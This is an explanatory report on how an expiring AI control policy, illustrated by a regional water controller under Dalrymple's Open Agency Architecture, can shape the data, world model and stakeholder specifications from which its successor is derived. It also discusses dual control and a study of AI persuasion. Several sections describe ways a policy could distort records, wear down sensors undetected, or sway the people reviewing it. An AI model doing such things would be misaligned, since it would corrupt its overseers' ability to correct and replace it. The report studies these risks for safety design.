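# How an Expiring AI Policy Can Influence the Derivation of Its Successor

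## What is an expiring AI policy, and how is its successor derived?

In artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule that determines a system's next action from its past observations and actions. A thermostat, for example, follows a simple policy of switching the boiler on below 19 degrees. Engineers usually leave a policy in place until someone decides to change it. Some proposals in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI, instead give the controlling policy a fixed end date. When it expires, people derive a replacement from scratch, using updated descriptions of the world and of what they want.

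An end date limits a policy's mistakes to one term and gives a society that has changed its mind a regular chance to act on the change. But by that date the old policy has acted, for a week or for decades, on the world that its designers will measure again and on the people whose wishes they will collect. Some of these effects will carry over into its successor. The protection that an end date gives depends on how much carries over, by what routes, and whether a policy could ever have a reason to use those routes.

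### A controller for a regional water system

Suppose a region has three reservoirs, a treatment works and pipes to 400,000 homes. Every hour, a controller reads the water levels, the pressures and the weather forecast, then sets the pumps and valves. This is a plausible application, as Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) lists water and wastewater operations among the possible uses of mathematically verified control. The controller's policy is the rule that determines the settings from the readings. The policy now in force is the incumbent, and the one that replaces it at the end date is the successor.

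Engineers need a world model, a formal description of how the world changes in response to actions, so that they don't have to find a good policy by trial and error on 400,000 homes. One line of the model might state that tomorrow's reservoir level equals today's level plus inflow, minus release and evaporation. Other lines would cover pump wear and the demand for water on hot days. Engineers also need a specification, a formal statement of what a policy must achieve and avoid, because the world model doesn't define any outcome, such as a dry river, as bad. Here the specification might require a minimum pressure at every tap, enough depth below the dam for fish, and a probability below 5% that any reservoir runs empty within the year.

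Suppose that two surveys disagree about how much water leaks from the pipes. A proposed policy has a 2% chance of emptying a reservoir if the first survey is right, and an 8% chance if the second is. An ordinary Bayesian gives each survey a weight. With three-quarters on the first, the risk is 3.5% and the policy passes. But the engineers may not have good grounds for those weights, and some other weights would make the same policy fail. They can instead keep both distributions in a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions kept together because the evidence is not enough to choose between them. A policy then has to pass under every distribution in the set, and this one fails because its risk is 8% under the second survey.

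In the proposal described below, credal sets are convex, so any mixture of two members is also a member. Including these mixtures does not make the test harsher. With weight *w* on the second survey, the risk is 2 + 6*w* per cent, which peaks at *w* = 1, so no mixture is worse than the worst of the original distributions. The main drawback of a credal set is caution. If the set is wide enough, no policy passes, and the engineers have to gather evidence that narrows it.

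### The Open Agency Architecture

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), by David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, gives a detailed plan for building a policy in this way. He wanted an AI system powerful enough to end what he calls the acute risk period, the years in which a badly built AI could cause a catastrophe, without causing one itself. The term "open agency" comes from Eric Drexler, whose model replaces a single opaque agent with separate systems that propose plans, evaluate them, and carry out tasks with schedules and budgets. Dalrymple separates learning about the world and about what people want, planning based on what has been learned, and acting in real time.

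In the water case, households, farmers, the water company and a fisheries agency would first send representatives, who would agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation with the help of an agenda-setting system. AI services called modellers then turn data and human ideas into a formal world model, which people check piece by piece, much as programmers review each other's code. Some modellers work adversarially, looking for courses of events that the current model allows but that would astonish a human expert, such as a reservoir that refills in a dry August. A version-control system records every edit, who has reviewed it, where people defer to one another, and where they have agreed to disagree.

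Elicitors do the corresponding work for the specification. They help people express their wishes in the formal language of the world model, and some of them search for outcomes that satisfy every stated wish but that people would hate, such as a water system in which every tap meets the pressure requirement but the water is brown. Preferences need their own version-control system because each one refers to things in the world model. If the modellers split "the river" into an upper and a lower reach, a clause about the river's depth no longer has a clear meaning, and somebody must rewrite it. Dalrymple borrows the programming term "rebase" for this rewriting. A new world model can therefore force a new specification even when nobody has changed their mind.

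Once both documents are ready, the search for a policy can start. Dalrymple proposes model-based reinforcement learning, which is trial and error inside the world model instead of in the region itself, and he wants it to produce good policies for many weightings of the stakeholders' preferences. A verified simulator supplies the search with pessimistic futures, chosen to expose how the current policy could go wrong. It finds them by branch and bound, a method that divides up the space of possibilities and discards whole parts of it once it has proved bounds on them. AI heuristics may speed up the calculation, but they don't affect its correctness.

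A bargaining solver next calculates what each policy is worth to each stakeholder. It selects a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one where no stakeholder could do better without another doing worse. Any random choices it makes use a public source that outsiders can verify. The stakeholders then receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it. They decide whether to deploy it by a weighted majority vote, or by another procedure that a weighted majority prefers.

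Once in force, the top-level policy makes high-level decisions, such as how much water each district gets this week. It leaves details, such as controlling individual valves, to narrow policies with very short horizons, and it sets their reward functions. A large ensemble of estimators provides it with information about the state of the world.

Much of this rests on three assumptions that Dalrymple states openly: that people can build and understand a sufficiently accurate world model, that they can write down features of the future whose absence makes catastrophe unlikely, and that computers can prove that a trained neural network avoids those features. He expected that any false assumption would show up before deployment, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, whose explainer *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023) Dalrymple proofread,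 thought the plan worth pursuing but its assumptions ambitious. They knew of no simulation that used credal sets, let alone one of the whole world. They noted that verification methods had gone from handling networks of a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022, but that model checking of trained agents still worked only in simple environments.

### How long a term lasts, and what happens at the end of it

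The end date comes from a further hypothesis, the Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis. As Dalrymple states it, designers can put time bounds on a reinforcement-learning problem so that high-performing agents avoid lock-in, meaning arrangements that later generations cannot undo. He was "pretty confident" of this. Designers would use a time-bounded objective, which gives a policy no reward for what happens after a fixed date. Kolly and Segerie add rewards that turn negative if an agent has not shut down gracefully by then.

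The two texts give very different term lengths. Dalrymple suggests that the founding coalition might limit the top-level policy to some number of decades, weighing the harm of certain kinds of lock-in during that time against the wait for a more ambitious solution to AI alignment. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow agents below it.

The length of the term changes what succession would involve. A twenty-year term means five successions in a century. A one-week term means more than a thousand in twenty years, and within each week a narrow role could pass through some ten thousand one-minute terms. A water controller with twenty years in office would help determine where people build houses and which crops farmers plant, and a generation of voters would grow up under it. A controller with a week could do little of that. But nobody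 can rebuild a world model and consult every farmer in a week, so nearly everything in the next derivation would carry over from the last one, and the stakeholders' review could easily become a formality. This would make the cumulative effect of many successive controllers harder to notice.

Kolly and Segerie also describe a "revert" operation, in which people delete the top-level policy and then repeat the earlier steps of modeling the world and the specification, searching for and verifying a new policy, and examining the result. Kolly and Segerie offer this as a remedy for buggy malfunctions rather than for misalignment, where a system competently pursues the wrong goal. They mention separately that the time limit lets people restart everything if the outcome is unsatisfactory.

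A regular cycle of expiry and fresh derivation is a reconstruction from parts that the two texts supply: an end date, models and preferences under version control, and steps that people can repeat. Neither text sets out a full succession procedure. They leave open who begins the new derivation and how long before the end date, whether the incumbent policy runs the pumps while the stakeholders negotiate its replacement, and what keeps the water flowing if they fail to agree. They also don't specify what follows a term that satisfied everyone, since the restart in the explainer is for unsatisfactory outcomes. Dalrymple's remark about waiting for a more ambitious form of alignment suggests that he expected a different sort of system to replace the last of these policies.

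### What became of the proposal

Nobody has built the architecture. In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to his post calling the draft "largely outdated" by the programme he had begun to direct at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme's founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), replaced the planetary plan with one closer to engineering. Its central idea was a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. ARIA would demonstrate gatekeepers in settings such as electricity grids and clinical trials. Dalrymple hoped successful demonstrations would produce a worldwide scientific consensus that frontier AI should operate only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

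Much of the succession process remained after the move. Dalrymple wanted AI tools to update world models using measurements from a running system. He asked for policies with finite-horizon guarantees, which cover a limited period, and for a backup policy to take over when verification of the main one fails. Stakeholders would decide whether to proceed with any new deployment.

The programme changed course in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in an interview with ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He saw much less value in paying a dedicated team to develop machine-learning abilities that would probably arrive anyway, and ARIA stopped selecting that team shortly before applications closed. ARIA later also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications because, according to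 its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, progress had falsified a hypothesis behind the original plan, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple has since become technical advisor, and Ammann now directs the programme.

In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann explicitly retreats from the programme's original aim. She writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The £18m once meant for machine learning now goes to tools that let AI agents produce formally verified software and models, with the first applications in cybersecurity. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice for the autumn 2026 call offers £2.5m to £3.5m to each team that builds security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

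So ARIA is not preparing an expiring policy to govern anything on the scale the 2022 post describes. But Ammann still wants workflows in which people and AI systems revise models, specifications and guarantees as they learn more, along with tools for provenance and run-time monitoring. She also still expects automated controllers for physical systems. Anyone who runs such a controller and periodically replaces it with one built on fresh data faces a smaller version of the succession problem, even outside the Open Agency Architecture.

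### The succession loop

This report uses its own notation, which neither Dalrymple nor his expositors use. πₖ is the incumbent policy in term of office *k*, and Mₖ and Sₖ are the world model and the specification from which people derived it. One turn of the loop goes as follows.

1. The incumbent πₖ acts. Its actions, together with the state of the world at the start and outside events such as droughts and elections, produce a history Hₖ.
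2. Sensors and people record part of that history. Their records join the older ones to form the data Dₖ₊₁.
3. Modellers revise Mₖ in the light of Dₖ₊₁ and obtain Mₖ₊₁.
4. Stakeholders who have lived through Hₖ revise Sₖ, in the vocabulary of Mₖ₊₁, and obtain Sₖ₊₁.
5. Policy search, verification, bargaining and review turn Mₖ₊₁ and Sₖ₊₁ into the successor πₖ₊₁.

In short:

πₖ → Hₖ → (Dₖ₊₁, Mₖ₊₁, Sₖ₊₁) → πₖ₊₁

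Derivation means the whole process that produces a policy, from the data to the final review. The short form leaves out the arrow from the history Hₖ to that review. Hₖ affects the review through the model and the specification, but it also does so directly, because the people who vote on deployment have lived through it and read a report on the world's present course, which the incumbent helped to set.

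In the water region, one turn of the loop might happen without anyone falsifying a reading or misleading a voter. The incumbent keeps the water pressure high, so households install power showers. The meters then record high demand, and the new world model predicts that it will continue. When people are asked what they want, they say they want showers that work. The incumbent's habit has thus become a requirement on the successor, which also keeps the pressure high.

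### Succession influence

We can define the incumbent's influence on its successor only by comparing it with a baseline policy *b* that might have run the region instead. Let Next(*x*) be the successor that people would have derived if policy *x* had acted during term *k*, from the same starting point and with the same weather and other outside events. The succession influence of πₖ relative to *b* is the difference between Next(πₖ) and Next(*b*).

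This influence can be measured in several ways. One could run both successors through a simulated year of 8,760 hours and count the hours in which they set the pumps differently. If they differ in 438 hours, the influence by that measure is 5%. Since the bargaining solver may use random numbers, a fair comparison must use the same numbers in both derivations or compare the full range of successors each could produce. A harder problem is that only one of the two histories happens, so Next(*b*) is an estimate, and the most up-to-date model for estimating it is Mₖ₊₁, which the incumbent helped to produce.

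A claim that a policy influenced its successor is incomplete without a baseline for comparison. For safety specifications, Dalrymple proposed to bound the probability that a controller harms people who would have been unharmed had it done nothing, and Ammann keeps the comparison with doing nothing as an example. That baseline is sensible for measuring harm but works badly for succession here, because a water controller that does nothing leaves 400,000 homes without water, and the next derivation would begin in an emergency. Any competent incumbent would then appear to have an enormous influence on its successor. The schedule that human operators followed before the controller arrived is a more useful baseline, because it isolates what the incumbent did differently.

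Some influence is unavoidable whatever the baseline. It would disappear only if the incumbent's actions didn't differ from the baseline's in any way that could affect the derivation, or if the designers discarded all evidence of those differences. Discarding that evidence would defeat the purpose of deriving a policy afresh, which is to learn from the term that has just ended.

This influence is often beneficial. Suppose the incumbent lowers the pressure at night in a few districts, and the flow meters show how much less water escapes. The surveyors can then settle their disagreement about leakage, which narrows the credal set. The worst-case risk of the policy that failed earlier falls from 8% to 4%, so it now passes. The successor can waste less water on precaution because its predecessor ran a useful experiment. If the incumbent had held the pressure constant for the whole term, the surveyors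 would still disagree, and the next controller would have to be as cautious as before.

The definition therefore measures the size of a difference, not whether the difference is good. It does not measure incentives either, since a policy can heavily shape its successor without being rewarded for it. Judging whether a difference is good requires tracing how it arose. The leakage experiment changed the successor by making the world model more accurate, but the same meters and modellers would also pass on a change that made it less accurate.

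## How can a policy's actions distort the data and the world model?

Modellers build the next world model from a record that the incumbent's actions have shaped, which can happen in four ways. The incumbent determines which situations arise. If it never lets a reservoir fall below 40%, nobody will have readings of how the pumps behave at 30%. It influences which measurements people take, for instance by sending inspection crews to some districts more often than others. It can damage instruments or alter files, making the record inaccurate. It also changes the region itself, as when steady high pressure led households to buy power showers, so even a flawless record describes a region that would have been different under another controller.

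The record is false only if instruments are damaged or files are altered, but the world model can be wrong even when every entry is true. Suppose one pipe in ten leaks, in both the old town and the suburbs. The controller sends crews to 80 pipes in the old town and 20 in the suburbs, and they report eight leaks in the old town and two in the suburbs. Modellers who count leaks but not inspections will conclude that the leak problem is four times as bad in the old town, and a successor built on their model will keep sending crews there. Dividing by the number of inspections corrects the mistake. The modellers can't make this kind of correction for the reservoir below 40%, because they have no readings to reweight and can only extrapolate.

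In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. They distinguish covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur, from concept shift, a change in how outcomes depend on inputs. If a reliable water supply draws new farms into a dry valley, the mix of customers changes, which is covariate shift. An existing household that buys a power shower and then uses more water on an equally hot day is an example of concept shift. Krueger and colleagues stress that such shifts can be desirable, and give the example of a system that warns drivers of collisions. When it works, drivers brake and the predicted collisions don't happen. But if the system's log is used as data for a successor, its many warnings and few crashes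 look much like a record of false alarms.

### The pneumonia records

Something close to this happened in medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced rules that people could read, and according to one rule, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

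The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their risk of dying fell below that of the general population. But the project needed to know how asthmatic patients would fare at home, and the records contained little evidence of this because hospitals seldom sent them there. An admission rule based on the prediction could have denied these patients the care that had lowered their risk.

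In this report's terms, the hospitals' existing practice was the incumbent, the risk predictor was the world model, and the proposed admission rule was the successor. The mechanism is the same even though the incumbent consisted of doctors' habits rather than software. More data of the same kind would not have helped. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of model on 9,847 of the patients and found the same pattern. The usual check, testing a model on patients left out of the training data, would not expose the error either, because those patients had received the same care.

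Whether the model is wrong depends on what it is used for. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone bases treatment decisions on it. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under existing practice. A successor's designers are always choosing a new practice, so they need to know what would happen under it.

The project's researchers caught the asthma rule because they could read it and already knew that asthma is dangerous. They could easily correct a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that had learned the same pattern, by changing a single weight. They were more worried about patterns that nobody had spotted. On one dataset, their neural networks scored 0.86 for separating patients who died from those who survived, against 0.77 for logistic regression, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.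 The researchers still rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The later model assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. Randomising patients' care would settle the question, but it is usually unethical.

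The same records show how choices about measurement affect a model. Staff entered a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble, when they had not measured it or assumed it was normal. The model associated the zero with lower risk, apparently because doctors seldom ordered the test for patients who looked healthy. The zero therefore reflected a doctor's judgement, which it would no longer do under a new policy of testing everyone. For heart rate, 91% of patients had a zero, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently coded every rate in that range as normal, which removed the actual values from the data.

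### Which surprises reach the modellers

A world model improves when somebody notices an error in it. The adversarial modellers in the Open Agency Architecture can catch some errors in advance, but an event that the model wrongly excludes may be discovered only during operation. Dalrymple doesn't describe how the modellers would learn of such events. A water company would probably rely on alarms and logs, both of which the incumbent policy affects.

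Suppose the company forwards a report whenever the pressure in a district differs from its target by more than 10%. A new leak opens, but the incumbent pumps harder and keeps the pressure within 4% of the target, so no report goes out. The leak shows up only in the pumps' electricity use, which the modellers will not see unless somebody thought to include it. The better the incumbent controls the pressure, the fewer reports its world model's errors will trigger.

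Logs have a different weakness, because many control systems use a model to identify and discard readings that seem implausible. In a drought worse than any on record, correct readings can look like sensor faults. If the software fills the gaps with the model's forecasts and records them as readings, the old model will appear more accurate than it is. For example, an average error of 10% on real readings will appear to be 7% if forecasts make up three in ten entries. Labelling the filled entries would let modellers exclude them.

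Dalrymple writes in a footnote that model-checking, the automated proof that a policy meets its specification, already rules out deliberate tampering with physical sensors, because it covers the entire world model and the policy search has no other source of information. He adds that combining the outputs of many estimators makes collusion between them less feasible. This protection covers only what the world model includes. For example, mechanical flow meters tend to under-read as they wear, and heavy flows wear them faster. If the world model omits meter wear, a policy that sends a surge through the pipes every morning can pass verification and, without any deliberate tampering, leave its successor with meters that under-read. Extra meters would help only if they wear differently, and ten of the same make on the same pipe would drift together.

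Complete and accurate reporting would remove all of these errors. It would not help when two different world models predict exactly the same record, because no reading could then favor one model over the other. A controller that does its job in a regular way can produce such a record.

### Learning about a system under control

Engineers use the term closed-loop identification for estimating how a system behaves from data recorded while a controller is reacting to it. They often have to use such data. A company cannot cut off 400,000 homes to see how its pipes behave without the controller, for example. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) point out in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* that safety or production needs may forbid disconnecting the controller, and that in economies and living organisms the feedback may be part of the system.

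The controller's actions depend on the state of the system, so the record mixes the effect of an action with the reason for it. For example, pumps work hardest when pressure is lowest, so someone who merely correlates the two will find that more pumping goes with less pressure. Gustavsson and colleagues show that methods based on correlation can return the inverse of the controller's own rule instead of the system's behaviour. Modellers who made this mistake would build the inverse of the incumbent's policy into the world model as a description of how the water system behaves.

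Other methods, which build in the order of cause and effect, often give correct estimates under feedback. Feedback need not make these estimates less accurate, and the most informative experiment may even require it. But Gustavsson and colleagues give a simple case in which these methods also fail. If the controller's correction is always the same multiple of the deviation, infinitely many descriptions of the system fit the data equally well, even if the multiple is known. Switching between two different multiples resolves the ambiguity, as does independent knowledge of how the system behaves without the controller.

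### A successor derived from an uninformative record

A small example shows what this ambiguity can do to a succession. The example and its numbers are original to this account, though the ambiguity is the one that Gustavsson and colleagues describe. Let *x* be the deviation of a district's pressure from its target, *u* the correction from the pumps, and *x′* the deviation an hour later:

x′ = ax + bu + noise

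In reality *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 1. Left alone, a deviation grows by a fifth every hour, perhaps because households that notice a drop in pressure start filling baths and tanks. The incumbent applies the rule *u* = −0.7*x*, so its gain, the size of its correction per unit of deviation, is 0.7. Substituting the rule into the equation gives

x′ = (a − 0.7b)x + noise = 0.5x + noise

Deviations halve every hour, as the record shows. A longer record would give a more precise estimate of the 0.5, but it would not help determine *a* and *b* separately, because every pair with *a* = 0.5 + 0.7*b* fits. One such pair is *a* = 0.64 and *b* = 0.2, a false model in which deviations shrink without the pumps and the pumps have little effect. If the pressure starts 10 units below target in the real district, it drifts to 12 below while the pumps add 7, so it ends 5 below. The false model predicts the same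 result, with the deviation shrinking to 6.4 below and the pumps adding only 1.4.

If the designers adopt the false model and want a successor that removes deviations completely within the hour, they need a gain *K* for which 0.64 − 0.2*K* = 0, so *K* is 3.2. In the real district, the multiplier is then 1.2 − 3.2 = −2. A pressure 10 units too low becomes 20 too high, then 40 too low, then 80 too high. A formal proof that this successor is stable would contain no mistake, but it would apply only to the false model.

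An hour of the failure would be enough to tell the two models apart, but a gentler experiment would have done the same. If the incumbent had used a gain of 0.9 for one day, the recorded multiplier would have been 0.3. Raising the gain by 0.2 would have lowered the multiplier by 0.2, so *b* = 1 and therefore *a* = 1.2. Small random variations in the pump settings would also work.

With a more complicated incumbent, the data might have been enough to find *b* without any experiment. For systems with multiple inputs and outputs, *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* gives conditions on a controller's complexity under which the data suffice without outside disturbance. In the example, if the incumbent also subtracted 0.1 times the previous hour's deviation, the record would give coefficients of 0.5 for the current hour and −0.1 for the previous hour. The −0.1 can only come from the pumps,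 so *b* = 1.

That inference holds only if the modellers are right that the pipes don't respond to the previous hour's pressure. If they might, part of the −0.1 could come from the pipes, and the record would be ambiguous again. Gustavsson and colleagues prove the broader point that when a linear controller follows one unchanging, noise-free rule, the record alone is in general not enough to confirm that the estimated system is the real one.

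### When caution brings the incumbent back

A credal set offers a defence, because it makes the designers prepare for the worst of the models that fit. Suppose they know from the pumps' design that *b* lies between 0.2 and 1.2. For a successor with gain *K*, the multiplier in each surviving model is

a − bK = 0.5 − b(K − 0.7)

The designers look for the *K* that makes the largest possible size of this multiplier as small as it can be. Raising *K* above 0.7 helps least if the pumps are weak and overshoots most if they are strong. The best compromise makes the two errors equal:

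0.5 − 0.2(K − 0.7) = 1.2(K − 0.7) − 0.5

This gives *K* ≈ 1.41 and a worst-case multiplier of about 0.36. The real multiplier is 1.2 − 1.41, or about −0.21, so the district is stable and recovers faster than it did under the incumbent. The same test rejects the gain of 3.2, which has a worst-case multiplier of size 2.5 and would have made the district unstable.

The outcome changes if the designers can't rule out a negative *b*. Harder pumping could conceivably lower the district's pressure by draining a main that feeds it. Any *K* above 0.7 now gives a multiplier larger than 0.5 in the models with negative *b*, and any *K* below 0.7 does the same in the models with positive *b*. *K* = 0.7 is the only gain at which *b* drops out of the formula, leaving a multiplier of 0.5 in every model, so the best cautious gain is the incumbent's. The designers would settle on 0.7 because it is the only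 gain that anyone has seen in use, although nothing shows that it is a good one. With full knowledge, they would choose 1.2.

Very little doubt is enough to cause this. As the lower limit on *b* falls from 0.2 towards zero, the cautious gain rises from 1.41 to about 1.53. As soon as the limit becomes negative, the gain drops to 0.7. The change is abrupt because the designers insist on the best possible worst case. If *b* could be as low as −0.01, a gain of 1.2 would have a worst-case multiplier of 0.505, barely above the incumbent's 0.5, so designers willing to accept that small loss could still choose that gain.

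The size of the succession influence depends on what the designers know. Take as the baseline a human schedule with a gain of 0.9, under which the record would have shown a multiplier of 0.3. The same cautious method then yields these successors:

| What the designers know about b | Successor's gain after 0.7 | Successor's gain after 0.9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
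| b is between 0.2 and 1.2 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 0.09 |
| b may be negative or positive | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

If the designers have full knowledge, the predecessor's gain doesn't affect the successor's. If they are moderately uncertain, a lower predecessor gain leads to a slightly higher successor gain. If they are uncertain about the sign of *b*, any difference in the predecessor's gain carries over in full to the successor's. An uninformative record can therefore make a cautious derivation reproduce the incumbent policy, however freely the designers search for alternatives.

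A derivation under the Open Agency Architecture would be less mechanical than this, since several gains might pass verification and go on to the bargaining stage. The incumbent would still have an advantage, because all the surviving models had to fit its record and so give the same predictions of how its rule performs. If conditions stay the same, the incumbent will meet any bound on pressure that its record meets. A rival needs evidence about situations that never arose, such as a reservoir below 40%, and without that evidence the credal set may be so wide that the rival fails verification.

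### The cost of finding out

Engineers have studied the trade-off between controlling a system and learning about it since 1960, when A. A. Feldbaum began publishing his theory of dual control. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) summarizes the theory as requiring a controller of an uncertain process both to direct the process towards the objective and to probe it, disturbing it to find out how it responds. These tasks conflict because a probe departs from the action that currently looks best.

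*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that ordinary adaptive control uses only past observations, whereas a dual controller also accounts for future observations and how its current actions will affect what it can learn from them. In principle, engineers can calculate the best dual controller by working backwards from the final step, but the calculation is generally intractable. A common shortcut is to treat the current estimate as true. For some systems this gives the best policy, a property called certainty equivalence. The designers who chose a gain of 3.2 relied on certainty equivalence where it did not hold.

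In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) measured the value of caution and probing in a system much like the pressure example. The system ran for two steps, with *a* known and *b* uncertain, and they evaluated each first input with 10,000 simulated runs. Caution mattered more than probing in most of their cases. In one such case, where the expected value of *b* was −0.5, certainty equivalence gave a first input of 2.53, while the best input was 1.63.

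The exception was a case in which the expected value of *b* was zero. Four of the five methods they compared set the input to zero, which gave no information about *b*, at an average cost of 24.10. Their own method, which assigns a value to future information, set it to 2.40 and reduced the cost to 18.70. The best input, 1.67, gave a cost of 17.60. An input of zero plays the same role here as the gain of 0.7 in the pressure example, since its consequences don't depend on the unknown *b*.

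Caution can also increase the uncertainty that caused it. *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a set of 2025 lecture notes from DTU Compute, describes how uncertainty about *b* makes a cautious controller act more weakly. The weaker signal reveals less about *b*, so the uncertainty grows. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, a term at least as old as Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971).

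A successor that could experiment early in its term might escape the incumbent's rule, and planning for the worst case can require such experiments. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, studies systems in which *a* is known but *b* is uncertain, even in sign. In a single-variable version with *a* = 1.2, the gain must lie between 0.2 and 2.2 to stabilise the system if *b* is 1, and between −2.2 and −0.2 if *b* is −1, so no fixed gain works in both cases. Rantzer's controller adds randomness to its input until it has enough data, then switches to certainty equivalence. In his simulation of an unstable system with two state variables, the controller did nothing for three steps because exploration wasn't yet worthwhile. It then randomised its input for one step and quickly learned the unknown values.

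Experiments are less useful in the pressure example because the range for *b* includes zero. If *b* is zero, *a* must be 0.5, and deviations halve every hour whatever the pumps do. Experiments can't improve performance in that case, so no successor can beat the incumbent's worst-case performance, however quickly it learns. Evidence from outside the record could change this, such as factory tests showing that the size of *b* is at least 0.2, whatever its sign. A successor could then identify *b* in a short trial and cancel deviations in every model still consistent with the evidence. Over a long enough term, that gain would outweigh the performance lost during the trial.

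*Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (Bartos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a full succession. It studies a learner that periodically derives a new controller from data gathered under its earlier ones. If the learner always adopts the controller that looks best on current estimates, it can get stuck because those estimates stop improving. Even a nearly optimal controller may fail to generate the data needed to find the optimal one. The paper's algorithm therefore reduces the penalty on states and inputs about which past data contain little information. The paper proves that the algorithm's total performance shortfall, relative to a controller that knew the system from the start, grows with the square root of time. Running it four times as long only doubles the total shortfall, which halves the average.

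These guarantees cover linear systems and require a good initial guess, so they don't carry over directly to a region full of people. But the rule for when to replace the controller is relevant to expiring policies. The learner of Bartos and colleagues does so only after a minimum time has passed and a measure of the information in its data has doubled. A policy with a fixed end date, by contrast, expires even if the modellers have learned nothing new from the record.

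An end date also weakens the case for experiments late in a term. In the problem that Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated, learning has no value at the final input, because no later decision could use the information. Uncertainty about *b* still makes the best final input smaller. That input is proportional to *m*/(*r* + *m*² + *v*), where *m* is the estimate of *b*, *v* is the variance of that estimate, and *r* is the penalty on using the input. With *m* = −0.5, *v* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, uncertainty cuts the input by slightly more than half. When a water controller expires, however, its successor makes later decisions. A pump test in the last month of the term could still settle the sign of *b* for the next derivation, but a time-bounded objective would include only the test's disturbance to that month's supply.

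## How can a policy change the specifications its successor must meet?

Even with a flawless world model, the incumbent could influence its successor considerably, because the successor's specification comes from people who have lived under the incumbent for a term. In the Open Agency Architecture, their wishes become a specification in four stages: setting an agenda, talking with elicitors, translating the wishes into the vocabulary of the new world model, and bargaining. The incumbent can affect every stage. It may change people's minds, but it can also change the specification without changing what anyone wants.

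### Wants and information

Suppose the incumbent delivers water to the farms every August. Some farmers replace their wheat with orchards, which take years to mature and would not survive a dry summer. At the end of the term, they ask for a guaranteed August supply. Their tastes may not have changed, since they still want to make a living, but they now need August water to do it. Suppose a householder also asks for August water, because she has come to love a green lawn. Her tastes have changed. The two requests would look alike in the specification, even though compensation for the trees would satisfy only the farmers.

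People's answers also depend on what they know. After a term without shortages, few residents remember what a week of rationing is like, so they may ask for smaller reserves than they would if they remembered. After one badly handled shortage, they may ask for too much. Elicitors would find it hard to separate such beliefs from preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that current methods for learning what people value also pick up their beliefs, moods and biases, and they call all of these together the "cognitive state". If a woman opposes a new reservoir because she wrongly believes it would flood her street, elicitors may record that she dislikes reservoirs, and the resulting clause would stay in the specification even after she learned of her mistake.

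### How far can AI systems move people's judgement?

A controller that only sets pumps and valves affects people's opinions through what they experience. An AI system that talks to people can affect their opinions more directly. This includes the elicitors, whose whole job is to talk to people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that compared AI models with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a human or an AI model that argued for the proposal, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and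 nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They raised agreement by 8.3 points over the control group, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than that. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, with about 50 words per message and a 90-second delay.

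The volume of information seems to explain much of the advantage. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and a restricted one about 12, and the number of claims correlated closely with persuasive effect across the groups. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the claims were false. An elicitor that explains every option at length might therefore change a stakeholder's opinion even if nobody designed it to persuade.

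Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, which used real money, an AI model persuaded people to give 21p more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control chat did, compared with 7p more for professional canvassers. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

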